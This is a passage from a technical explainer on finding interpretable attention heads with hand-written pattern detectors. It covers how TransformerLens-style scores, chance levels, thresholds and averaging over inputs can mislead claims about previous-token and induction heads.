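# Finding interpretable attention heads with hand-written pattern detectors, and how best-head selection and averaging mislead

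## What attention heads and pattern detectors are

An attention head is one of many small units inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. For each piece of text the model processes, the head computes how much information to take from each of the other pieces. A pattern detector is a hand-written rule stating where that information should come from if the head has a particular function, such as finding the previous occurrence of the same word. To find a head with that function, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks learn, score every head in a model against the rule and report the one that fits best.

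### Tokens, layers and the attention map

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Every layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and in a standard transformer only the heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

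To do this, a head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices and gets a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the reading token with the key of each token it might read, using a dot product. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for the reading token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

```
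weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j
```

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, d is the dimension of the query vector, and both sums run over the tokens that token i can attend to.

The weights for one input form a table called the attention map, with one row per reading token. The map below is an invented example for a head in a GPT-style model, using the phrase "tea for two tea for two" with each word as one token.

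| Reading token | 1 tea | 2 for | 3 two | 4 tea | 5 for | 6 two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tea | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 for | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 two | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| 4 tea | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 5 for | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 6 two | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the fifth row, the second "for" puts 65% of its attention on the "two" in position 3. Rows 2 and 3 put nearly all of theirs on the first token. Each row must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and this head puts it on an uninformative token until the phrase starts to repeat. A head that shows its pattern only on inputs where the pattern applies is called a conditional head.

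The dashes come from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy that token from the input. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, learns by filling in words hidden anywhere in a passage, so it needs context from both sides and has no causal mask. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) studied BERT's attention maps on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found five heads that put half of their attention on the next token, which the mask makes impossible in a GPT-style model.

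Many newer models also block other cells of the attention table. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five sliding-window layers, where each token attends only to nearby earlier tokens, for every full-attention layer (four to one in the smallest model). If the word a head should attend to lies outside the window, the head cannot attend to it. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Qwen 3.5 mixes ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, which don't compute a softmax table. A detector written for full attention maps therefore covers only part of such a model.

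### Three patterns researchers look for

Most searches start from one of three patterns.

A **previous-token head** reads the token immediately before the current one. A **duplicate-token head** reads an earlier occurrence of the same token. An **induction head** reads the token that came right after an earlier occurrence: in a sequence [A][B]…[A], the second A reads B. On the tea phrase the three patterns fill these cells, marked P, D and I:

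| Reading token | 1 tea | 2 for | 3 two | 4 tea | 5 for | 6 two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tea | | | | | | |
| 2 for | P | | | | | |
| 3 two | | P | | | | |
| 4 tea | D | I | P | | | |
| 5 for | | D | I | P | | |
| 6 two | | | D | I | P | |

For example, the second "tea" has a duplicate in position 1, followed by "for" in position 2. The imaginary head from the earlier map puts 0.75, 0.65 and 0.70 on the three I cells, so it would score high on an induction detector.

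TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, has all three patterns built in. Its code makes the induction pattern by shifting the duplicate-token pattern one column to the right, just as the I cells sit beside the D cells above (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py*, 2026). The previous-token pattern is the same diagonal for every text. The other two depend on which tokens repeat, so they are empty when a passage has no repeats.

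That is one reason why researchers often look for induction heads on artificial text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used 25 random tokens repeated four times. Random tokens also rule out a simpler explanation. On real prose, a head might attend to a word because it is a plausible next word, whether or not it had followed the current word before. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for browsing attention heads, instead computes an induction score on ordinary text, where the pattern is scarce. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that classic induction accounts for under two percent of all attention on prose.

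Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. A single head compares the reading token with each candidate token, but the candidate B contains no information about the A before it. Olsson and colleagues describe a mechanism in which a previous-token head in an earlier layer first copies information about A into B's position. The induction head can then match the second A against that information. This takes two layers, and they found no induction heads in one-layer models.

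Their definition also requires an induction head to make the model more likely to predict the token the head attends to, so that [A][B]…[A] leads to B. They call the attention pattern prefix matching and the effect on the prediction copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) attributes prefix matching to the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and copying to the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. An induction detector that uses only the attention map therefore tests for prefix matching but not for copying.

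The patterns are also simplifications of what heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test of this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced a head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised pattern, then measured how much of the prediction performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For a previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact [A][B]…[A] matches recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches recovered another 10%. So, at least in those small models, the previous-token pattern almost fully describes where such a head attends, while the induction pattern is a reasonable approximation.

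Studies of larger models describe behavior that the sketch omits. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* finds that a token following a two-token match draws more than twice the attention of one following a single-token match. Saanum (2025) reports that some induction heads use the tokens before A to pick out the successor that correctly predicts what comes next. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches line endings by sound. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", which the literal pattern does not mark.

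### The search in four steps

The procedure is short:

1. Hypothesise a function, for instance "some head looks up what followed this token last time".
2. Write down the attention pattern that a head with this function should show on a chosen text.
3. Run the model on the text and score every head's attention map against the pattern.
4. Name the winner, the top-scoring head, as the head with that function.

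The score in step 3 can be as simple as the share of a head's attention that falls on the marked cells. In step 4, some researchers name every head that scores above a threshold, or the ten highest-scoring heads, instead of only the top one.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives induction scores for all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The top-scoring head, with 0.94, is L15H0 (head 0 of layer 15, counting from zero). It is nearly inactive on generic text, as one would expect of a conditional head. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) computed four scores for each of the 192 heads of another model, using 50 short passages of children's stories, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. Based on only these five detections, it proposes that the model's compressed form of attention forces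 induction heads into one layer.

BERT-base and GPT-2 small, which appear in much of the older work, each have 12 layers of 12 heads, so a search covers 144 candidates. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Newer open models have many more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the published configurations of the six models in its experiments, including OLMo-2 32B, from March 2025, with 64 layers of 40 heads, or 2,560, and Mistral-Large, with 88 layers of 96, or 8,448. The more heads a search covers, the more likely it is that the top one scores well by chance.

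Researchers use pattern detectors mainly because they need little compute. One run of the model produces the attention maps of all its heads, and scoring them takes only arithmetic. The obvious alternative is ablation, removing or replacing a head's output to see how the model's behaviour changes, which takes a new run for every head. Olsson and colleagues call ablation by far their most computationally intensive measurement. They tested each ablation on 10,000 examples and only ablated heads in their small models, but they computed pattern scores for the large ones too.

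A detector also needs no training. *What Does BERT Look At?* treats each head as a ready-made classifier that takes a word and returns the other word the head attends to most. The result is easy to interpret because an attention weight has a plain meaning and a researcher can check an attention map by eye. The documentation in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends its default score for "quick or exploratory investigations". Luger and colleagues similarly use extreme scores to quickly find heads worth a closer look. I think this modest use is hard to object to, but problems start when a conclusion depends on the score.

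### What a high score may support

When a head scores highest on an induction detector, a paper may claim that the head matches the induction pattern, that it specialises in induction, or that it causes the model to continue repeated text. These claims differ in strength, but published descriptions often shift from one to the next.

A high score means that much of the head's attention on that text fell on the marked cells, but it does not show why. In the tea phrase, every induction cell is exactly two tokens back, so a head that always attends two tokens back, whatever the words are, would attend to all three. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a block of 1,000 tokens, which puts the induction cells 999 tokens back. A head that always attends exactly that far back is much less plausible.

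A head is specialised if it serves one function markedly more than others, so showing specialisation requires checking what else the head does. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as helping to compute the width of a line of text by reading from one line break back to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the head also links the two tokens of a year (from "776" to "1" in 1776) and joins the pieces of long words. When a year or word is split into two tokens, the head reads from the second token to the first, so a previous-token detector would also pick out this head. *What Does BERT Look At?* concludes that particular heads specialise in particular aspects of syntax, but in its table of the best head for each grammatical relation, the tenth head in layer 4 ranks first for four different relations.

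The causal claim is about the model's output, but an attention map doesn't show what the head writes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them. It compares a probe of the whole head with a score based on prefix matching alone, and the attention-only score is worse at finding the examples that promote induction. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* tests the causal claim separately by ablating heads in order of their induction scores and comparing the effect with that of ablating random heads from outside the top 300.

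Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked in the opposite direction in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". They first looked for heads whose activity changed the model's answer, then inspected the attention maps to work out what those heads were doing. Some had the induction pattern and also copied on repeated random tokens. In the Mary and John sentences, though, their output mainly gave later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, rather than predicting the next token.

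The two routes do not always pick the same heads. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) adopted Wang and colleagues' list of three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small but replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the largest duplicate-token score in the model.

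## How a detector scores one head on one input

A detector scores a head by comparing the head's attention map with a table of the same size that marks the cells where attention should fall, then reducing the comparison to a single number. The head detector in TransformerLens does this in a few lines of Python and has two formulas for the number. The score also depends heavily on the text's length and on where the head attends when the pattern doesn't apply.

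### The pattern matrix and the two scores

A researcher gives the detector a model, a text and either the name of a built-in pattern or a table of their own. For a built-in pattern, the code builds the pattern matrix, which has a row and a column for every token, a 1 in each cell the pattern marks and a 0 everywhere else. The previous-token matrix has 1s on the diagonal just below the main diagonal. For duplicate tokens, the code compares every token with every other, writes a 1 where they match, and clears the main diagonal because every token matches itself. It then runs the model once and compares each head's attention map with the matrix.

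The default score, "mul", multiplies the two tables cell by cell, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the attention map. The other, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the tables, divides by the number of tokens and subtracts the result from 1. With A for the attention map, P for the pattern matrix and n for the number of tokens:

```
mul = Σ A(i,j) · P(i,j) / Σ A(i,j)
abs = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |A(i,j) − P(i,j)|
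```

Every row of the map sums to 1, so the denominator of "mul" is just n, and the score is the share of the head's attention that falls on marked cells. The TransformerLens documentation describes "abs" as based on the mean difference per cell, but the code multiplies that mean by n, which gives the average difference per row. A row of attention and a row with one mark differ by at most 2, which is why the documented range is −1 to 1.

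The documentation recommends "abs" for "precise examinations". With a pattern of ones and zeros, though, it contains no information that "mul" lacks. Take a row with k marked cells and suppose the head puts a total weight of m on them. The marked cells fall short of their ones by k − m, and the unmarked cells exceed their zeros by 1 − m, so the row's total difference is k + 1 − 2m. Summing over all rows, with K for the number of marked cells in the whole matrix, gives:

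```
abs = 2 · mul − K/n
```

On a given text, K and n are the same for every head, so the two scores rank the heads in the same order, except for ties created when the code rounds "abs" to three decimals. "abs" is more precise only when a researcher writes a pattern with fractions in it, such as 0.2 on one token and 0.8 on another, because "mul" doesn't distinguish that split from the reverse.

The same equation shows that the documented range does not hold when a row has several marks. For a text of one token repeated five times, the duplicate-token matrix has ten marks. A head that attends only to earlier copies, whenever any exist, scores 0.80 on "mul" and −0.40 on "abs". No head could do better on that text, yet the documentation describes 1 as a perfect match. "mul" has the opposite weakness because extra marks can never lower it, so a matrix that marks every visible cell gives every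 head a score of 1.

### Chance level and ceiling

A head unrelated to the pattern still puts some attention on the marked cells. The simplest such head spreads its attention uniformly, and its score can serve as the chance level. The ceiling is the score of a head that follows the pattern perfectly.

For the previous-token pattern in a GPT-style model, both are easy to work out. The token in row i can attend to i tokens, so a uniform head puts 1/i on the previous one. The first token has no predecessor and contributes nothing. On 5 tokens the uniform head scores

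```
(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 1.283 / 5 ≈ 0.26
```

and a perfect head scores 4/5, because the first token has to attend to itself. On 100 tokens, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.19, which gives a chance level of 0.04, and the ceiling rises to 99/100.

| Previous-token pattern | 5 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform head, "mul" | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Perfect head, "mul" | 0.80 | 0.99 |
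| Uniform head, "abs" | −0.29 | −0.91 |
| Perfect head, "abs" | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.26 is about the chance level on a 5-token text but six times the chance level on a 100-token text. Interpreting a detector score therefore requires the chance level and the highest possible score for that text length. To put scores from different texts on one scale, a researcher can subtract the chance level from each score and divide by the difference between the highest possible score and the chance level. A "mul" score of 0.30 then becomes 0.08 on the short text and 0.27 on the long one.

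Uniform attention is a lenient comparison, and for patterns that depend on the words, a positional baseline is usually harder to beat.

mlxterp's *Tutorial 5*, from the documentation of a software library for inspecting language models, shows why this matters in practice. It looks for previous-token heads in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, using the text "The quick brown fox". The best match is L0H2, with a score of 0.747. The library puts a start marker in front of the text, so with one token per word the map has five rows.

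How good a score of 0.747 is depends on the formula, which the tutorial doesn't state. If the score is a share of all attention, like "mul", it lies 90% of the way from the chance level to the ceiling. If it's an average over only the four tokens that have a predecessor, it lies 63% of the way from the chance level of 0.32 to the ceiling of 1. L0H2 beats a uniform head in both cases, and it may well be a previous-token head. But the evidence is only four rows, and one of them is weak evidence because the token before "The" is the start marker, where most heads in this model put a lot of attention anyway. A head that always attends to the start marker would get 0.20 on "mul" from that row alone. On 100 tokens it would get only 0.01, so running the same test on a paragraph would remove most of the doubt.

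### Leaving out the first token and the current token

A conditional head that attends to the first token when its pattern doesn't apply gets a lower score, even if it follows the pattern whenever the pattern does apply. TransformerLens therefore has an option to exclude attention to the first token, and another to exclude each token's attention to itself. The first option sets the first column of the table to zero, whatever token is there, and the second sets the main diagonal to zero.

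With "mul", the code sets the excluded cells of the attention map to zero before dividing, so the score becomes a share of the remaining attention. With "abs", it sets the differences in those cells to zero but still divides by n. Excluded cells then count as perfect matches, so excluding them can raise the score but never lower it.

The invented head from the tea phrase puts a total weight of 2.10 on the induction cells over six rows, so its "mul" score for induction is 0.35. Excluding the first token raises the score to 0.75, and excluding the current token as well raises it to 0.86. The higher scores are arguably fairer for a conditional head like this one, because three of its six rows had no induction cell to attend to.

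The exclusion can also greatly overstate how well a head matches a pattern. In mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide*, head L2H20 of the same Llama model has a first-token score of 0.999. If the remaining 0.1% of its attention fell mostly on previous tokens, "mul" without the first token would score it as an almost perfect previous-token head. A researcher who uses the exclusion should therefore also report how much attention was left. With both options on, the chance level also rises: a uniform head scores 0.55 for the previous-token pattern on 5 tokens, up from 0.26.

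Two details in the source code, as of April 2026, can cause mistakes. First, when a researcher passes a list of texts with the name of a built-in pattern, the function calls itself on each text without passing on the other settings. It then returns plain "mul" scores for all heads, averaged over the texts, without warning, even if the researcher asked for "abs" or an exclusion. Second, when "mul" is used with an exclusion, the code overwrites the attention map itself. If the researcher supplied stored activations to avoid running the model again, the excluded cells will already be empty in the next call that uses them.

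### Scoring by the most-attended token

*What Does BERT Look At?* checked only whether the token with the largest weight was the right one. The maximum most-attended-token accuracy is 1, because it covers only the rows that have a right answer. For the previous-token pattern on 5 tokens, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.32.

One head can score higher than another on accuracy but lower on "mul". Here are two invented maps for a five-token text, with the previous-token cells in bold.

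Head A:

| Reading token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | **0.60** | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.30 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.20 | – |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.15 |

Head B:

| Reading token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | **1.00** | 0.00 | – | – | – |
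| 3 | 0.00 | **1.00** | 0.00 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.00 | **0.45** | 0.00 | – |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.45** | 0.00 |

Head A attends most to the previous token in every row, but never strongly. Head B attends only to the previous token in two rows and attends most to the first token in the other two.

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| "mul" | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| "abs" | −0.08 | 0.36 |
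| "mul" without the first token | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| "abs" without the first token | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Most-attended-token accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Head B scores higher than Head A on every version of the TransformerLens score and gets the maximum on one of them, while Head A has higher accuracy. Which one to call a "previous-token head" depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is about how much information the head carries over from the previous token, "mul" is more relevant, because the head's output is a weighted sum and so the size of the weights matters. Accuracy suits a claim about which token a head attends to most. But it counts a lead of 0.40 over 0.30 the same as a lead of 1.00 over 0.00, and when the lead is small, a slight change in the text could flip the result.

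### The prefix-matching score

For induction, most researchers use a score of its own, which Olsson and colleagues introduced as the prefix-matching score. The text is a string of random tokens that repeats, and the score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* writes it out for a string of N tokens that occurs twice:

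```
I = 1/(N−1) · Σ a(i, i−N+1),   for i = N+1 to 2N−1
```

Here a(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. The sum covers only the second copy, where every token has an earlier occurrence, so a perfect induction head scores 1.

Other papers use the name "induction score" for a different quantity. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) multiplies the attention map by a matrix of induction cells and divides by all of the head's attention, which is the "mul" formula. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also divides by total attention, and averages over 1,000 random sequences. On a string that occurs twice, half the rows of the full map have no induction cell, so dividing by all attention limits a perfect head to about 0.5. The tea-phrase head scores 0.35 by this method and 0.70 by the prefix-matching formula, so comparing induction scores across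 papers without checking the denominator can give an error of a factor of two.

Using more copies also requires choosing what to divide by, because a token in the fourth copy has three earlier occurrences and so three induction cells. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses four copies of 50 random tokens, adds up the attention on matching cells and divides by the 150 tokens in the last three copies. Averaging over all the marked cells instead would give a perfect head only 0.5, because the attention in each row sums to one no matter how many cells are marked. The "abs" score works especially badly on a text with four copies, where a perfect induction head gets about 0 on "abs" but about 0.75 on "mul".

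The chance level falls as the string gets longer. A uniform head has a prefix-matching score of 0.014 on two copies of a 50-token string and 0.0007 on two copies of a 1,000-token string. Few researchers need to worry about scores this low, but chance scores are much higher on very short strings. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models on contexts from 4 to 2,048 tokens and scored them on strings of 50 tokens, or half the context if that was shorter. For the model with a context of 4, the string has two tokens and a uniform head scores 0.29. A single cutoff for all the models might have made some appear to have weak induction heads just because the test strings were short. Aoyama and colleagues instead worked out separately what random attention looks like, and concluded that no induction heads formed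 in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

The choice of tokens also varies. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* leaves out the most frequent 4% and the least frequent 4% of the vocabulary, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses only common tokens.

Even with a good text, prefix-matching scores fall along what Olsson and colleagues describe as a continuum, though a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. They present three example heads from a 13-billion-parameter model, with scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. The lowest-scoring head illustrates literal copying, and the other two illustrate translation and a more abstract kind of pattern matching. So among strong candidates, a higher score evidently doesn't mean a purer example of the textbook function.

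### Thresholds

Scores are continuous, so a researcher who wants a list of heads has to choose a threshold. mlxterp's tutorial uses 0.3 for every pattern. When the input is 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, 14 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B count as induction heads. The five highest scores are 0.891, 0.890, 0.668, 0.550 and 0.467, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave only 4. mlxterp's guide recommends starting at 0.5 and lowering the threshold gradually, which at least shows how much the list depends on it.

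The same 0.3 is more than twenty times the chance level for induction, but it can be close to chance for other patterns. The tutorial tests the remaining head types on the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has ten tokens if each word is one token and the start marker comes first. The guide's example function measures attention to the current token as the mean of the main diagonal. A uniform head scores 0.29 on ten tokens, so a head needs only a slight preference for the current token to pass. The chance level for the first-token score is also 0.29 if that score is the mean of the first column.

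That may account for a few of the 510 heads that mlxterp counts as first-token heads, but probably not for most of them. Language models are well known to attend to the first token, and the guide describes the start marker as a "no-op" sink for tokens that don't need to attend elsewhere. But a label that fits all but two of a model's heads does little to distinguish them. It also overlaps with the other labels. The tutorial finds 12 previous-token heads and 22 current-token heads, and at least 30 of these 34 labels must belong to heads that are also labeled first-token.

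A threshold can even lie outside the range of possible scores. Another example function in the guide measures attention to nearby tokens. It adds up each row's attention to the current token and the three before it, then divides by the number of cells rather than the number of rows. Each row's weights sum to 1, but a row can add up to four cells to the count, so the highest possible score on the ten-token sentence is 0.29, and no head can reach the example's threshold of 0.4. A function for sparse attention has the opposite problem. Its score is based on how few weights in each row exceed 0.1. Because each row's weights sum to 1, at most nine can exceed 0.1, so on a text of 100 tokens every head, even one with perfectly uniform attention, scores at least 0.91 and passes the guide's threshold of 0.7.

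These are teaching examples, and nobody seems to have based a scientific claim on them. But anyone can make the same mistake in a new detector, and scoring two made-up attention maps, one uniform and one perfect, would quickly reveal it.

### Words that span several tokens

Detectors count tokens, but the functions researchers have in mind often concern words. When a tokenizer splits a word, a detector may mark a cell where a head with the hypothesised function would not attend.

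Suppose the phrase "model interpretability" occurs early in a text and "model" appears again later. If the tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the induction pattern marks "interpret", the token right after the first "model". A head that copies whole words might attend to "ability" instead, where the word is complete. It would then score zero on this row, although it attended to the right word.

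*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses two scores for this reason, one for attention to the next token and one for attention to the last token of the word. It compares heads that copy tokens with heads that copy concepts, meaning whole words or similar units, in models including Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The concept-copying heads tend to have high last-token scores, so a search that uses only the next-token score can miss them. A few heads in each model score well on both. Random tokens, the usual test text for induction, don't form words, so a word-copying head has no words to copy.

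Split words can also make a detector accept the wrong heads. The head that Luger and colleagues found linking the pieces of long words would look more like a previous-token head on a text full of technical terms than on one with short, common words. A researcher can check whether this affects a result by scoring the rows that continue a word separately from those that start one.

### Detectors written by language models

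Researchers no longer have to write every detector by hand. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python program for each head in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The language model received a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and wrote a function to predict the whole attention map from the text alone. It then saw the program's best and worst predictions and could revise the program once. They kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the final 1,664 programs for about $150.

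A program of this kind is more demanding than a matrix of ones and zeros, because it has to predict where the head rests when there is nothing to find. Hayes and colleagues score the prediction by intersection over union (IoU): the smaller of the two weights in each cell, summed over the map, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Since the rows of both maps sum to 1, IoU is a simple function of s, the share of attention that the two maps have in common:

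```
IoU = s / (2 − s)
```

The paper's abstract gives a median IoU as high as 70% on the stories, which means 82% of the attention was in the right place. The fit was worse for BERT than for the GPT-style models.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program written for some other head scored higher than the head's own program. Letting each head use the best program in the library raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives higher final means, 0.69 and 0.74). Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That's plausible, but it also means we learn little from a good fit about what is particular to a head.

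The first token explains much of this. Many GPT-2 heads fit programs that attend mainly to it, and Hayes and colleagues warn that these heads may behave quite differently on other tokens. They compared their programs with three chance baselines: uniform attention, one random token per row, and one random column for the whole map. They did not include a baseline that always picks the first token, which would have been the one to beat for heads that attend mostly to it.

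## What averaging over inputs hides

A detector scores one head on one text, but claims about a head usually cover many texts, so researchers average. Some average the attention maps and then score or inspect the result, which can erase the pattern of a head that attends to content whose position varies between texts. Others score each map and average the scores, which can hide a head that is active on only some inputs.

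### Averaging the maps

Suppose a head always attends from the last token of a sentence to the verb, and four five-token sentences have their verbs in four different positions. The last row of the head's attention map then looks like this:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
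| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention. With p for the weights in the row:

```
H = −Σ p_j · ln p_j
```

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when one token gets all the attention and ln k when k tokens get equal shares. Each of the four rows has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the first four tokens of every sentence would have exactly the same average, so the averaged map can't distinguish the two heads.

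Averaging attention maps before scoring them works for positional patterns. The previous-token pattern marks the same cells in every text of a given length, and "mul" only adds up the attention in those cells, so scoring the averaged map gives the same number as averaging the scores. In ordinary prose, the induction and duplicate-token cells change from text to text, so there is no single pattern matrix to compare an averaged map with. If the texts are random tokens repeated after a fixed distance, these cells stay the same and averaging is safe.

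Head L5H1 in GPT-2 small has a pattern that averaging attention maps over inputs would hide. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the model on Wikipedia sentences and found that this head attends to individual words in repeated phrases. Its attention spans 14.2 tokens on average, the longest distance of any head, and its mean entropy is only 0.41. Vig and Belinkov computed the entropy of each row before averaging, so the head still counts as sharp. *What Does BERT Look At?* also averages entropies rather than maps, so when it reports that some heads in BERT's lower layers put at most 10% of their attention on any one word, those heads really are diffuse.

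Researchers still publish averaged maps, particularly for image models. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) average each head's map over the validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The averaged maps for DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, mostly concentrate around the centre. A head that always attends to the centre would produce such a map, but so would a head that follows the main object, if photographers tend to put it in the middle. Nozawa and colleagues also print maps from a single image next to the averages, which helps readers see what averaging might hide. Their training method aims to make different heads attend to different places, and an averaged map is suitable evidence for a claim about places.

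### Averaging the scores

Scoring each map first avoids this problem, because the pattern matrix moves with the content. But take a head that scores 0.9 on 10% of inputs and 0.02 on the rest. Its average is

```
0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.108
```

A head that scores 0.108 on every input has the same average. A threshold of 0.3 rejects both, and a head that scores 0.15 on every input ranks above both.

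The uneven head should rank higher if the 10% are the only inputs on which the function applies, because it is then close to a perfect match. If the function applies to every input, the head fails on 90% of them.

The same thing happens within a single text, because "mul" is an average over rows. Suppose a head links direct objects to their verbs, and one word in twenty is a direct object. In long texts that proportion hardly changes, so the head gets about the same low score on every text, even though it does nothing of interest in 95% of the rows. When a function concerns particular words, a researcher therefore has to look at the scores of individual rows, because even the full list of scores per text will not reveal the pattern.

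### Why so many heads are conditional

When a conditional head in BERT has nothing to find, it often attends to the separator, a marker placed after each passage. According to *What Does BERT Look At?*, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Most of the inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so uniform attention would give the separators 1/64 of the total.

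For example, in head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The paper proposes that attending to the separator is a "no-op" for such words.

Alternatively, the separator might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, heads processing the separator should attend broadly over the passage, but they put more than 90% of their attention on the two separators. The paper also computed gradients, which measure how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. Larger changes could still matter, so this doesn't prove that the separator is inert, but it fits the resting explanation much better than the alternative.

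GPT-2 has no separator token within a sentence, and its heads put much of their attention on the first token instead. Vig and Belinkov found that the first token receives 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. They call this null attention and exclude it from their analysis.

The remaining attention then indicates when a head is active. For 7 of 16 parts of speech, Vig and Belinkov found a head whose share of remaining attention from words of that type is more than twice the average over heads. In the first layers, where heads put little attention on the first token, the shares follow how common each part of speech is. The sentences that produced the largest weights illustrate how narrow the conditions for activity can be. L11H2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", and L10H10 attends from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates.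 Neither head would score well on a detector whose score is averaged over all the tokens of an ordinary text.

### Scoring only the tokens that matter

The obvious remedy is to score only the rows where the function applies. *What Does BERT Look At?* tests the direct-object relation only on words in that relation, so the head's attention on other words doesn't affect the score. Scored this way, the head in layer 8 picks the right word 86.8% of the time. For entropy, Vig and Belinkov similarly drop every row with over 90% of its attention on the first token and rescale the others, so the figure of 0.41 for L5H1 describes the head when it is active.

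Averaging over inputs can reverse a ranking of heads. Suppose a researcher uses the previous-token pattern to look for a head that joins the pieces of split words. In the invented example below, 10% of the rows are for tokens that continue a word.

| Head | Rows that continue a word | Other rows | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-joining head | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Weak previous-token head | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
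| Strong previous-token head | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

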